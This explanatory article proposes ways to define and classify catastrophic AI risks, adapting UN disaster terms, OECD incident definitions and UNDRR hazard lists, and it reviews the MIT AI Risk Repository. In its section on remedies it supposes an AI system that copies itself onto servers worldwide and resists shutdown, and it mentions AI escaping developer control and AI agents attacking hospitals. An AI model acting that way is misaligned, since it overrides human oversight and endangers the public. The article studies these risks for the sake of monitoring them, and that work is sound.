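# How to define and classify catastrophic risks from AI so that they can be monitored and compared

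## What a risk classification is for and the terms it needs

A risk classification is a set of defined categories of danger, with rules for deciding where a particular danger or event belongs. Disaster agencies use such schemes for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Researchers, governments and companies are drawing them up for artificial intelligence (AI), where the dangers range from a hiring program that turns down qualified applicants to AI-assisted attacks on power grids and systems that their developers can no longer control. Most of the catastrophic cases have not happened, so there are few past events to check the categories against, and drawing them well matters more than usual.

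There are too many lists of AI risks, and they overlap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks in 24 categories. These came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published risk lists, which had condensed them from more than 1,700 documented risks in 74 frameworks. Different frameworks can list the same danger under different headings, so 1,700 overstates the number of distinct dangers. Suppose a fraudster clones a finance director's voice and talks a clerk into transferring two million dollars. The call fits under fraud in one framework, deepfakes in another, cyberattacks in a third, and loss of trust in what people see and hear in a fourth. Anyone who adds up the frameworks counts it four times, and anyone who compares two of them may conclude that one country has a fraud problem and another a disinformation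 problem when the calls were alike.

### What the categories are for

The right categories depend on what the classification is for. Some classifications exist so that records from different countries can be compared, such as a count from Brazil with a count from Japan. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants this for AI. To design its common reporting form, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes, one of them a portal for product recalls. They kept the fields that appeared in at least three schemes and added some to fill gaps, ending with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. They argue for agreeing on a common form before countries build their own systems, because aligning the systems afterwards would cost more.

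Warning is a different purpose, and it requires categories based on things that people can observe before the harm occurs. In the United Nations' disaster terminology, an early warning system combines knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, a way to send out warnings, and people who are ready to act on them. If one part fails, the whole system may fail.

A classification can also determine legal duties and entitlements, in which case its boundaries must be clear enough for an official to decide whether an event qualifies. For example, "major disaster" is a legal status under the Stafford Act, the main US federal disaster law. A major disaster declaration comes after an incident and gives the federal government broad authority to help states, localities and families recover (Congressional Research Service, 2015). After especially damaging events, people have discussed adding a "catastrophic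 declaration" to the law.

Statisticians, analysts who issue warnings, and regulators can each correctly classify the same event differently. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might break into a hospital's network on a criminal's instructions and take down the appointment system for two days. The statistician wants to know what harm followed, to whom, and through which kind of system. The analyst is less interested in the cancelled operations and would file the event by how the agent got in, next to last month's twenty failed attempts, which harmed no one. The regulator has to decide whether it was a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's definition, reprinted in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers death and serious harm to health, but for critical infrastructure it requires a "serious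 and irreversible disruption". Two days of downtime that technicians then repair may well not count as irreversible. In that case, if no patient was seriously harmed and no other part of the definition applies, the event belongs in the statistics and the warning file but not in the legal category.

### The terms, in a river town and in a hospital

Disaster specialists use the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which a town on a river can illustrate. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. In this town it is flooding, which can happen when heavy rain pushes the river over its banks. The exposure is the people, houses and waterworks that the water could reach. Vulnerability is how easily the water harms them. A house on stilts and a basement flat on the same street may be equally exposed, but the flat is much more vulnerable.

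Risk is the chance and size of future harm, and it depends on the other three together. In the simplest arithmetic, suppose a flood has a 1% chance of coming in any year, 2,000 houses stand in its reach, and it would destroy a tenth of them:

0.01 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 houses a year, on average.

If the town lets a developer build another 1,000 houses on the flood plain, the figure rises to three, although the river has not changed. (Real estimates add up floods of many sizes. The United Nations also counts a fourth ingredient, capacity, which is the resources a community has for managing the risk.) The lax planning that allowed the houses is a driver, a background condition that increases the risk without being a hazard event. The UN's examples include poverty, climate change and unplanned urbanisation.

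An incident is a particular event at a particular time and place, such as a river flooding forty houses one night. If the water had stopped just below the top of the embankment, it would have been a near miss. An indicator is a defined quantity that somebody measures repeatedly, such as the river level an engineer reads from the upstream gauge every hour. Severity thresholds and triggers are easy to confuse. If the town council decides to call any flood that destroys more than 500 houses catastrophic, that number is a severity threshold, and crossing it does not by itself require anyone to act. A trigger is a rule that requires someone to act once a condition holds, such as a rule that the police start evacuating when the gauge passes four metres.

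In the hospital case, the hazard is intrusion into computer networks by AI agents. Exposure covers every hospital whose systems an agent can reach. The UN definition ties exposure to "hazard-prone areas", which has to be adapted here because exposure to an agent depends on network connection rather than location. Vulnerability comes from unpatched software, shared passwords, and wards that cannot fall back on paper. The risk is the chance that intrusions will interrupt care over a given period, such as the next year, and the number of patients affected. Competition between developers to release capable agents quickly is a driver. The two-day outage is the incident. If an administrator had spotted the agent and cut it off before it reached anything important, the intrusion would have been a near miss.

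For an indicator, testers could record how often each new model breaks into a standard practice network. For a severity threshold, the experts in the Delphi study (a survey in repeated anonymous rounds) used more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, according to the study team's summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). Harm to one hospital would fall far below that threshold. A trigger might be a duty to notify a government agency the first time a model breaks into the practice network unaided. Internationally, the AI field lacks triggers most of all. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that reporting requirements are emerging in law and policy, but no operational criteria exist for when an incident should go beyond national handling.

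The parallel with floods weakens because an agent, or the person directing it, looks for vulnerable targets such as unpatched servers. The chance of an attack therefore depends partly on the target's vulnerability. Multiplying an average chance of attack by an average vulnerability, which roughly works for houses in a flood, would understate the risk to the weakest hospitals.

### What the OECD means by an incident and a hazard

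"Hazard" causes the most trouble for anyone who moves from disaster work to AI, because the OECD gives the word another meaning. Perset and Aranda draw the line between harm that has happened and harm that could have. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of any of four sorts:

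- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same wording except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

So the hospital outage is an AI incident, and the intrusion that the administrator stopped is an AI hazard. But if the agent had already opened patients' files, a privacy lawyer could argue that it had harmed the patients' rights and that the intrusion was therefore an incident. Whether something counts as a near miss depends on which harms one has agreed to count. The OECD's list is long, and Perset and Aranda's notes extend it to psychological harm, damaged reputations, hate speech and copyright infringement.

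Their notes also use "AI hazard" for near misses, "AI-related risks" and features of a system's design, training and operating context. In the river town, the same word would cover the water that stopped below the embankment, the chance of a flood next year, and a weak spot in the embankment. This matters little in a news database but is a problem in a classification meant for monitoring, because one can count near misses by the month but cannot count a chance or a design feature in the same way. It is safer to keep "hazard" for the source of harm, as disaster agencies do, and to say "near miss" for the event.

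The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats both definitions and explains how the organisation applies them every day, using language models to sort clusters of news stories. The models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An event first labelled an incident therefore becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. This means the label depends partly on how journalists wrote the story. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to end up as a separate event. The page puts the yield at around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and at thirty in another, which is a reason not to read much into the totals.

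Perset and Aranda also define more severe levels. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or a comparably grave form of the other harms. They say that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Many governments probably needed this flexibility to agree on a definition, but it means that incidents can't be compared across jurisdictions at the upper end of the scale, where catastrophic risks lie.

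### Disaster and catastrophe

In everyday English a catastrophe is a very bad disaster, but emergency managers often mean something more specific. The United Nations defines a disaster as a serious disruption to a community or society, at any scale, that occurs when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. According to a note to the definition, the effects may test or exceed the community's ability to cope with its own resources, and so may require outside help. The definition doesn't specify a death toll. The UN vocabulary has no entry for "catastrophe". The nearest term is "large-scale disaster", which means one that requires national or international assistance.

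A report from RAND, a US research organisation, addresses the missing term, "catastrophic". In *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?*, Roberts and colleagues (2026) start from the general understanding that catastrophic incidents have more severe consequences than others, cover a larger area and last longer. They also treat "catastrophic" as something an incident can become while it is under way. They identify eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise the danger early, and suggest diagnostic questions to use in planning and during the incident. A severity threshold based on deaths classifies an incident once the deaths have been counted, but managers need to judge where the incident is heading while they are still responding to it.

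Severity, area and duration are all matters of degree, but planners at the Washington Military Department, which handles emergency management for Washington State, described something closer to a difference in kind. In a catastrophe, responders in the region cannot carry out even the first steps, because they have lost too many of their own people, buildings and vehicles. Neighbouring communities cannot send help, because the same event has hit them just as hard. Managers need several days to find out what has happened. A disaster, by contrast, can draw more helpers than anyone can coordinate. SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay on the lessons of Hurricane Katrina, describes a huge plant fire in Canada that stayed within one community, where a researcher found that 348 organisations had turned up, including 31 fire departments.

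This is a reason to ask how many places an AI failure strikes at once, as well as how many people it hurts. If an agent shuts down one hospital, ambulances can drive to another. They can't if a flaw in widely used software lets agents shut down every hospital in a country on the same night, and foreign help then depends on whether other countries run the same software. Perset and Aranda used the UN test of coping capacity to define their top level, the "AI disaster", as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They defined no higher level, so an overwhelmed town falls into the same class as an overwhelmed continent.

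### Why disaster agencies standardised their terms

The hazard lists underlying the UN definitions were untidy, though the definitions now look settled. Under the Sendai Framework, the UN's disaster-reduction agreement for 2015 to 2030, countries report their losses through a shared online system. The system had a menu of 74 hazards, and countries could add their own. By October 2019, they had reported on 1,200 "separate" hazards, according to the *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020) from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk reduction office. Many differed only in spelling, or in being singular or plural, and countries could enter the same hazard in different languages, such as English and Arabic. UNDRR staff merged the entries into 318, but warned that the shorter list was a guide based on their own experience, not a scientific product.

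UN agencies, scientific bodies, insurers and national governments all kept lists of hazards, but the lists differed in which hazards they included and how they defined them, and there was no comprehensive common set. Databases of disaster losses also differed. UNDRR cites a comparison of five sources that found differences large enough to affect conclusions about the total cost of disasters and which hazards cost the most.

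As a result, some countries did not report deaths from heatwaves or air pollution, so a blank in the record could mean either that there were no deaths or that the country had not counted them. Without complete information about the hazards, governments also found it harder to write national strategies that covered all of them and to build warning systems that handled several at once. In May 2019 UNDRR and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, set up a working group to define the hazards one by one, which led to a list of 302.

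The General Assembly adopted its definition of "hazard" in February 2017, more than two years before UNDRR counted the 1,200. Countries had agreed on the general word but still named particular hazards as they liked. AI is at roughly the same stage, with an agreed OECD definition of an incident but dozens of incompatible lists under it. UNDRR also found that no agreed set of measures existed for exposure or vulnerability across its whole range of hazards. Anyone who classifies AI risks can therefore use the disaster agencies' terms, but will find no ready standard for measuring these two of the three components of risk.

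## Deciding what counts as an AI hazard

A list of AI hazards needs a narrower rule for inclusion than "anything that could cause harm". The working group of UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) had this problem with the UN's broad definition of a hazard, which UNDRR said could lead to an "almost infinite" list. The group therefore wrote tests for what to include, and anyone drawing up a list of AI hazards can try them.

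### The three entry tests

The group started from names already in use. It combined existing glossaries, including a 2014 catalogue of natural perils, a list from the World Health Organization and the hazards that countries had reported under the Sendai Framework, and surveyed about 500 experts on the draft. A hazard stayed on the list only if it passed all three tests:

- It can affect a community. This keeps out dangers that strike people separately and that call for care of the individual rather than action across a whole system.
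- It is measurable in space and time, because a hazardous event happens in a particular place during a particular period.
- Measures against it exist, both to prevent the harm and to respond to it. UNDRR's explanation of the test also allows for measures that people could develop in future.

Measles passes all three tests because outbreaks spread through unvaccinated communities, have a place and a date, and can be prevented with a vaccine. Thunderstorm asthma, in which a storm sets off asthma attacks, fails two because the group judged that it mostly affects individuals and that nobody has a specific way to prevent it. Self-directed violence fails the community test because the cases tend to occur independently. But the same list includes "suicide cluster", so a harm that fails as a set of separate cases can still pass when the cases are connected.

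Some AI harms that look individual pass the community test because so many people use copies of the same model. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to one patient harms an individual, but if a flaw in the model makes it recommend that dose to everyone who asks, the harm reaches a community, even though each patient uses the chatbot alone.

UNDRR wrote the tests to keep the project manageable. They do not change the definition of a hazard, so something that fails them may still be dangerous.

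### What the group left out

The group also excluded three categories. The first was complex human activity in which it is hard to identify a single hazard or a small set of them, such as a global financial crisis (UNDRR's example). The second was compound and cascading hazards, in which several hazards coincide or one sets off the next. The third was underlying drivers, so the list includes heatwaves and floods but not climate change.

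Some exclusions depend on how broadly an entry is worded. The group left out the global financial crisis but included "financial shock". What counts as a hazard also depends on who is classifying it. Someone planning for earthquakes sees a fragile water system as a vulnerability, while the engineer who runs it may treat its failure as the hazard.

The group had the most trouble with hazards that arise from human behaviour. It found no established body of science on these "societal" hazards, and it knew that governments might be sensitive about some of them. It listed eight, mostly forms of violence and conflict, partly because some countries were already reporting them. The experts who revised the list in 2025 found that the category has no clear boundary, because every other hazard also affects society and commonly sets off societal hazards (UNDRR and ISC, *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard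 Information Profiles*, 2025). For most societal hazards other than financial shock, they also found no clear warning signs shortly before the event.

They kept all eight anyway, and moved suicide cluster over from the biological hazards to make nine. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that the UN list allows hazards with little scientific evidence and no short-term warning signs, provided that someone can describe an event. Excluding an AI hazard on either of those grounds alone would be inconsistent.

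### What a hazard profile records

Each hazard on the list has a profile, a standard record in which the reader finds the same fields in the same order. The original template appears in slides by the working group's chair, Murray (2020), in *UNDRR / ISC Sendai Hazard Definition and Classification Review*. It asked for a main definition of at most two sentences, taken from the highest available authority, and a longer scientific definition that was preferably measurable. Authors also had to name the organisation responsible for keeping the definition up to date. In the 2025 version the fields are:

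- a definition, with common synonyms;
- a scientific description;
- a metric and a numerical limit, where these exist;
- any relevant UN convention or treaty;
- examples of drivers, impacts and ways to manage the risk;
- the hazards that can trigger this one, and those it can trigger;
- who usually monitors the hazard, and how;
- references and, where there is one, a coordinating agency.

A hazard can enter the list without an agreed numerical limit, since authors fill in that field only where a limit exists. The entry test requires that people can identify where and when the events happen, which is easier than agreeing on a limit. For AI, the hardest field to fill in may be the coordinating agency. The World Meteorological Organization can maintain the definition of a tropical cyclone, but no body has the same authority to define, for example, an AI system's escape from its developer's control.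 Without such a body, each country or company will probably adjust the definition to suit itself.

### The 2025 revision

The revised list in UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) has 281 hazards, down from 302 in the first list, although the preliminary report of May 2025 gave the new total as 282. Both lists have eight types of hazard: meteorological and hydrological, extraterrestrial, geological, environmental, chemical, biological, technological and societal. The number of geological hazards fell most, from 35 to 25, mainly because the revisers merged or moved entries. For instance, they combined four tsunami entries that had differed only in what caused the wave. The shorter list does not mean that the world became safer, and a change in the number of listed AI hazards would be an equally poor measure of danger.

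The revisers also added group ("chapeau") profiles that cover related hazards together. Geologists distinguish at least 19 kinds of landslide, and there are too many dangerous chemicals for each to have its own profile. The group profile on toxic gases gives general information that applies to all of them. It now covers phosphine, whose separate profile the revisers removed because accidents with it tend to be small. They added a separate profile for ammonium nitrate because of the number and scale of its explosions.

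This is a good model for AI because methods of attack change between committee meetings. A group profile on intrusion by AI agents could cover a new technique from the day it appears. If the technique then caused enough serious incidents, it would get its own profile.

The old codes numbered all the hazards of each type in a single series. A tropical cyclone, for example, was MH0057. Its new code, MH0309, has three parts: MH for the meteorological and hydrological type, 03 for the cluster of wind and pressure hazards, and 09 for the hazard itself. The next hazard added to that cluster can be MH0310 without changing the other codes. Codes for group profiles end in 00, such as MH0600 for flooding.

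A table links each old code to its successor and notes whether the revisers continued, renamed, merged, moved or removed the entry. Without it, nobody could join records from before 2025 to later ones. Mistakes can easily get in. In the preliminary version, for example, mpox had the same code as cholera, BI0204. The online list now has mpox as BI0224.

The cyber entries are the closest to AI, and they have the weakest link between old and new codes. UNDRR and ISC refer to eight old cyber profiles, but their table lists ten old codes. Malware, data breach and cyberbullying continue from the old list, while advanced persistent threat, denial of service, supply chain attack and social engineering are new. For six of the old codes, including those for outages, misconfigured software and the Internet of things, the table gives only the word "reorganized" and no successor. A country that recorded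 network failures under "outage" cannot tell from the table where to record new ones. An AI list should name a successor for every retired code or state that it has none.

### Where AI stands on the UN list

None of the 281 hazard names in the *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) on PreventionWeb, UNDRR's website for sharing information about disasters, contains the terms artificial intelligence, machine learning or autonomous systems. The seven cyber hazards are the closest entries. Several others cover harm that AI could help to cause, such as biological agents, critical infrastructure failure and financial shock.

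The seven definitions in PreventionWeb's *Cyber Hazards* (2025) do not mention AI either, and they fit it only partly. The definition of an advanced persistent threat requires an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, so it excludes a criminal with little of either who could do similar damage by directing a capable AI agent. Most of the seven also describe deliberate harm. If an agent wiped a company's records by mistake while trying to finish an ordinary task, the nearest entry would be data breach, which covers security incidents that make data unavailable. The old list had entries for faults with no attacker, such as misconfigured software, but the revised list no longer includes them as separate entries.

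Two years earlier, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) had pointed out that the profiles lacked AI-related hazards and suggested that an update could take this into account. Two of its co-authors, Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the ISC, then led the 2025 revision for their organisations.

The 2023 study set out to identify which of the original 302 hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts linked to UNDRR and used 254 responses. For each hazard they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate, among those who gave an opinion on it. All 26 who judged international armed conflict said yes, which made 100% agreement. Flash floods had 38 votes for and 39 against, or 49%. The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses and took the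 ten with the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption and hazards related to the Internet of things;
- international armed conflict and environmental degradation from conflict.

This method favours hazards on which a few people agree. A hazard with five votes for and none against would rank above one with ninety for and ten against. More respondents said that flash floods could escalate than said the same of war, but only because more of them had answered the question for flash floods. The results are a reasonable guide to where experts see potential for escalation, but they don't measure how likely escalation is. They also became dated quickly, since the Internet of things no longer has its own entry.

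Respondents said that climate change and AI were missing from the list. Stauffer and colleagues classed both as drivers rather than including them in the ten hazards, and suggested that the profiles lacked them because each groups many hazards together or is still emerging. They described AI as a "transformative process" that could worsen armed conflict, pandemics and other hazards. But they also wrote that AI poses an existential risk "in and of itself", which would make it more than a driver of other hazards.

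The spread of AI through the economy is a background condition, like climate change, but an AI agent breaking into a water company's network is an event with a time and a target. The UN was right to leave a general entry for "artificial intelligence" out of its hazard list, since it would be as unhelpful as one for "electricity". But it should have added some entries for specific AI hazards.

### How cascades return as links

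Leaving cascades off the list would be a serious loss if the scheme then ignored them, because many accounts of AI catastrophe are chains of events. The 2025 profiles bring them back as relationships between entries. UNDRR and ISC distinguish three:

- A triggering link means that one hazard causes another. A tropical storm floods the sewers, and the flooded sewers may then trigger cholera.
- An amplifying link means that one hazard changes the chance or size of a later one, as when drought makes wildfires likelier.
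- A compound link joins hazards that hit the same area or period and together do more or less harm than the sum of the two. An earthquake during extreme cold is an example.

The same links can describe a chain of AI events. Suppose an AI agent breaks into an electricity company and shuts down part of the grid, which stops a city's water pumps. The list needs entries for intrusion, power outage and water supply failure, with a triggering link from each to the next, but no separate entry for "AI-caused collapse of city services". If the intrusion happened during a flu epidemic that had already filled the hospitals, a compound link would record the coincidence. Separate entries let researchers count the intrusion once and still find the case when they study blackouts.

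The diagrams in the UN profiles show only triggering links. The text mentions amplifying links when information is available and largely leaves out compound ones. UNDRR and ISC admit that this is highly simplified, and that a link in a diagram does not mean the cascade happens every time. The simplification would be a bigger problem in an AI list. Stauffer and colleagues expected AI to do most of its harm by making other hazards worse, so a list with only triggering links would miss much of what people fear. An AI list needs a separate field for amplifying links, and a note of whether each link has been observed or is only expected.

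Links between kinds of hazard also differ from links between actual events. For events, UNDRR describes a World Meteorological Organization method that gives each event a unique identifier and records its name, time, place and links to other events. Landslides, strong winds and a storm surge can all be linked to the cyclone that caused them. An AI incident database could do the same, recording fifty hospital outages with a single cause as fifty outages linked to one intrusion campaign.

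### Six AI candidates

Only some of the dangers people most often propose for an AI list pass the three tests easily. In the table, "model weights" are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Candidate | Can it affect a community? | Is it measurable in space and time? | Do measures exist? | Result |
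|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run network intrusion | Yes, through hospitals, power or water | Yes: the machines entered, and when | Yes: patching, monitoring, backups | Passes |
| AI help with biological weapons | Yes, through an outbreak | Yes, for an attack or an attempt | Yes: model safeguards, checks on DNA orders, vaccines | Passes as an attack prepared with AI |
| Theft of model weights | Only if someone then misuses the model | Yes: the servers, and the date of copying | Yes: access controls, encryption | Doubtful as a separate hazard |
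| Competition between developers | Only through other hazards | No particular place or period | Yes: shared safety rules | Driver |
| Concentration of power | Yes | For a coup, yes; for a slow build-up, hardly | Some: courts, elections, competition law | Doubtful until split |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | No agreed measure yet | Some: laws that reserve decisions for people | Doubtful |

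Network intrusion is the easiest case, if "space", like exposure, refers to network connections. Biological weapons need more careful wording because the UN list already has an entry for biological agents, and the release of a pathogen is the same kind of event whether or not AI helped. An AI list can include attacks and attempted attacks in which a model gave real help, and link them to the UN entry. The general availability of such help belongs in the profile as a driver.

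Theft of a model's weights is clearly an event, but the copying hurts only the developer. A community is harmed later, if the thief uses the model to attack someone. The UN list already includes data breach, which covers the loss of confidential data. The simplest solution is to file the theft there and add an amplifying link to network intrusion and biological attack. A separate entry would make sense if thefts became common enough to need their own monitoring, as ammonium nitrate explosions did.

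The UN defines a driver as something that raises exposure or vulnerability, or reduces the capacity to cope. Competition between developers is a driver, but it can also make the hazard itself more likely, since it may lead a company to release a model after too little testing. The UN's definition does not cover that effect, so an AI scheme should widen it to include factors that make a hazard more likely.

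"Concentration of power" covers at least two things. If a few people used AI systems to seize a government, the seizure would have a date and a place and could pass the tests. A few companies slowly gaining control of most of the world's computing power would be closer to a driver, and the UN would probably exclude it as a complex human process. The group listed financial shocks but not general financial crises, which suggests listing the seizure and leaving out the gradual gain of control.

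Gradual loss of human influence is the hardest case to decide. It means that companies, courts and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer easily take them back. It can be slow and still count as a hazard, because the UN list includes sea level rise, soil erosion and biodiversity loss. But human influence has no agreed measure, as sea level rise does, so two observers could look at the same country and disagree about whether the hazard was present.

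### Must a remedy exist first?

A critic could object that the test about measures excludes the worst AI risks. Suppose an AI system copies itself to servers around the world and resists every attempt to shut it down. If nobody knows how to stop the system, this hazard would fail the test, and the list would cover only dangers people can already handle.

The thunderstorm asthma example partly supports the objection. The working group marked it down for lacking specific preventive measures and didn't mention whether anyone might develop them, although the group's own explanation of the test allows for future measures. A rater who followed the example rather than the explanation would conclude that the self-copying system fails the test too.

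The list as a whole fits the more generous reading. It includes volcanic gases and near-Earth objects, and UNDRR notes that an asteroid impact could, extremely rarely, cause a mass extinction. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a very large eruption at one in six per century, cite estimates that it could cut the food supply of between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people, and report that no global fund exists to prepare for one. People can't prevent an eruption, but they can store food and plan for failed harvests. Evidently a hazard can be listed if some measures against it exist, even if they are far from enough.

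The self-copying system meets those terms because developers can limit what a model can reach, test it before release, or decide not to build it, even if responders could do little afterwards. A stricter test would exclude the hazards that most need attention. It would also conflict with the 2023 study, in which one of the shared traits of escalating hazards is that they overwhelm the established capacity to respond.

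A hazard can also be recognised before there is a remedy for it. According to UNDRR, tsunami risk in the Indian Ocean was little understood before the tsunami of December 2004, and the region had no record of an event on that scale. Warning systems developed rapidly afterwards, and UNESCO published the first internationally recognised guidelines on assessing tsunami risk in 2009. A list limited to hazards with existing remedies would have left this one out when a warning was most needed.

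Under the generous reading, the test excludes almost nothing, because people can imagine a future remedy for almost anything. An AI list would do better to drop the test as a condition of entry and record in each profile whether the measures are proven, partial or missing. Missing measures would then be a reason to fund research.

The critic is right that the UN's rules could exclude severe AI risks from a list, but the other rules are more likely to do so. They could exclude gradual loss of human influence because it has no agreed measure, the slow concentration of power because it is a complex human process, and many catastrophe scenarios because they are cascades. Cascades can be recorded as links between hazards. For the rest, the list's maintainers could publish a second list of candidates they have not admitted, stating what evidence would change their decision on each and when they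 will review it.

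## Choosing what to sort by, and how existing AI taxonomies fare

Once a hazard has passed the entry tests, someone has to decide where on the list it belongs. The hospital outage, in which a criminal used an AI agent to take down the appointment system, is at once a case of misuse, a use of hacking capability, a network intrusion, an interruption of medical care and a problem for the health sector. Whoever writes a taxonomy (a scheme of classes and subclasses) has to choose one of these as the heading, and the choice determines what people can easily count.

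### Five things to sort by

| Sort by | Typical classes | Easy to monitor | Hard to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misuse, accident, an AI system pursuing its own goals | Which kind of remedy is needed | New events, because intent often takes months to establish |
| Model capability | Biology, hacking, AI research | New models, before release | Harm from weak or unreliable models |
| Hazardous event | Intrusion, power outage, release of a pathogen | Frequency, including near misses | Slow changes with no clear event |
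| Type of harm | Deaths, financial loss, violated rights | Total losses | Danger that has not yet hurt anyone |
| Affected sector | Health, energy, finance | Problems within one regulator's field | One failure that hits several sectors |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause to find the points where someone could intervene. It separates misuse from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted, and from systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of economies and institutions. Sorting by cause helps with choosing remedies, since checking customers' identities might stop a criminal but not an agent that goes wrong by itself. But it is a poor basis for weekly counts. When a hospital's screens go dark, the staff know within minutes what has failed, but may not know for months whether a criminal, a faulty agent or a careless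 contractor was responsible.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems partly by area of use. It sets strict requirements for systems used in biometric identification, critical infrastructure, hiring and credit, among others (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, 2026). Many of these areas already have a regulator that knows the businesses involved. But one general-purpose model may be used in all of them, so four regulators could record a single flaw as four unrelated problems.

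Capability gives the earliest information. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill before anyone has used it, although security staff may use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Records of deaths and losses are better evidence of danger, but they come too late for a warning. Counting events is a compromise between the two, because analysts can include failed attempts.

### Five tests for a taxonomy

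Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, judged that AI risk taxonomies generally fall short of good practice. Their classes overlap or leave gaps, and many rest on ad hoc criteria. Someone who wants to use a taxonomy for monitoring can check it with five tests:

- **One principle per level.** Classes at the same level answer the same question. "Misuse" and "job losses" do not belong side by side, because one is a cause and the other a harm.
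- **No double counting.** Each case has one class, or a rule states which class counts it.
- **Full coverage.** Every hazard within the taxonomy's scope has a place other than "miscellaneous".
- **Stability.** New technology can add entries without changing the meaning of old ones.
- **A data source for each class.** Somebody records cases or measurements, or realistically could.

A taxonomy can fail several of these tests and still introduce newcomers to the subject well, because the tests only assess whether people could use it to keep comparable records.

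### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most thorough attempt to bring the existing lists together is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues searched for published classifications of AI risk and found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that ranked the most likely candidates first, and ended up with 43 documents. From these they copied out each risk in its original wording. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

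To sort the risks, the team took the most suitable existing taxonomy, tried it on a sample, and changed it wherever risks did not fit. It started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas. The team added a seventh because many risks in the database concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves.

A single scheme proved impractical. Some of the source documents had very broad classes about how danger arises, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others had narrow ones such as "Noisy Training Data". Slattery and colleagues could not fit either kind into the other, so they made two taxonomies and gave each risk a place in both where they could:

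- The causal taxonomy has three fields. They record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option.
- The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. They cover discrimination and toxic content; threats to privacy and security; misinformation; misuse by malicious actors; the ways people rely on AI systems; harm to society, the economy and the environment; and AI systems that are themselves unsafe, faulty or limited.

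The domain taxonomy does not sort by a single principle at each level. In the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe it as classifying risks by their effects. Discrimination and misinformation are effects, but "malicious actors" are a cause. Among the subdomains, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a capability, while "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are drivers. A chart of the 24 subdomains therefore mixes harms with the things that lead to them.

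The causal taxonomy does better, since each field records only one attribute. Its weakness is that this information is often missing. The coders chose "other" for intent in 31% of the risks, for timing in 25% and for the responsible entity in 20%. They also followed the original wording closely. If an author wrote that "the model generates" biased text, the coders recorded an AI system as the cause, even where the author may have blamed the developers. The nearly equal shares for AI systems (41%) and humans (39%) may therefore partly reflect how the risks were worded.

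Double counting is also a problem. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, and they put each risk in the one that seemed most relevant. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or misuse. On the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the subdomain on dangerous capabilities to include harm by "malicious human actors", which another domain also covers.

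*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort the repository's risks into the seven domains, and it agreed with the MIT labels 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved misuse, misinformation and system safety. Rao and colleagues found that many were not clearly errors, because the risk fitted both domains. The experiment does not show how many mismatches came from overlap between domains and how many from mistakes by the model or the MIT team, in which one person coded each risk. Even so, if two sorters disagree on one case in six, a 10% rise in a domain from one year to the next could come from a change of sorter.

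The repository's great strength is its coverage. The frameworks it draws on covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covered all of them. (The exact scores need checking. In their text, Slattery and colleagues say Gabriel and colleagues covered the most subdomains, 19, but their detailed table lists 16 for that work and 19 for Gipiškis and colleagues.) Of the 1,612 risks in the repository in 2025, the team could place 87% in the domain taxonomy. But the repository covers only the literature, so it will miss any danger that nobody has yet put in a taxonomy. The search also excluded work in languages other than English and frameworks for a single sector.

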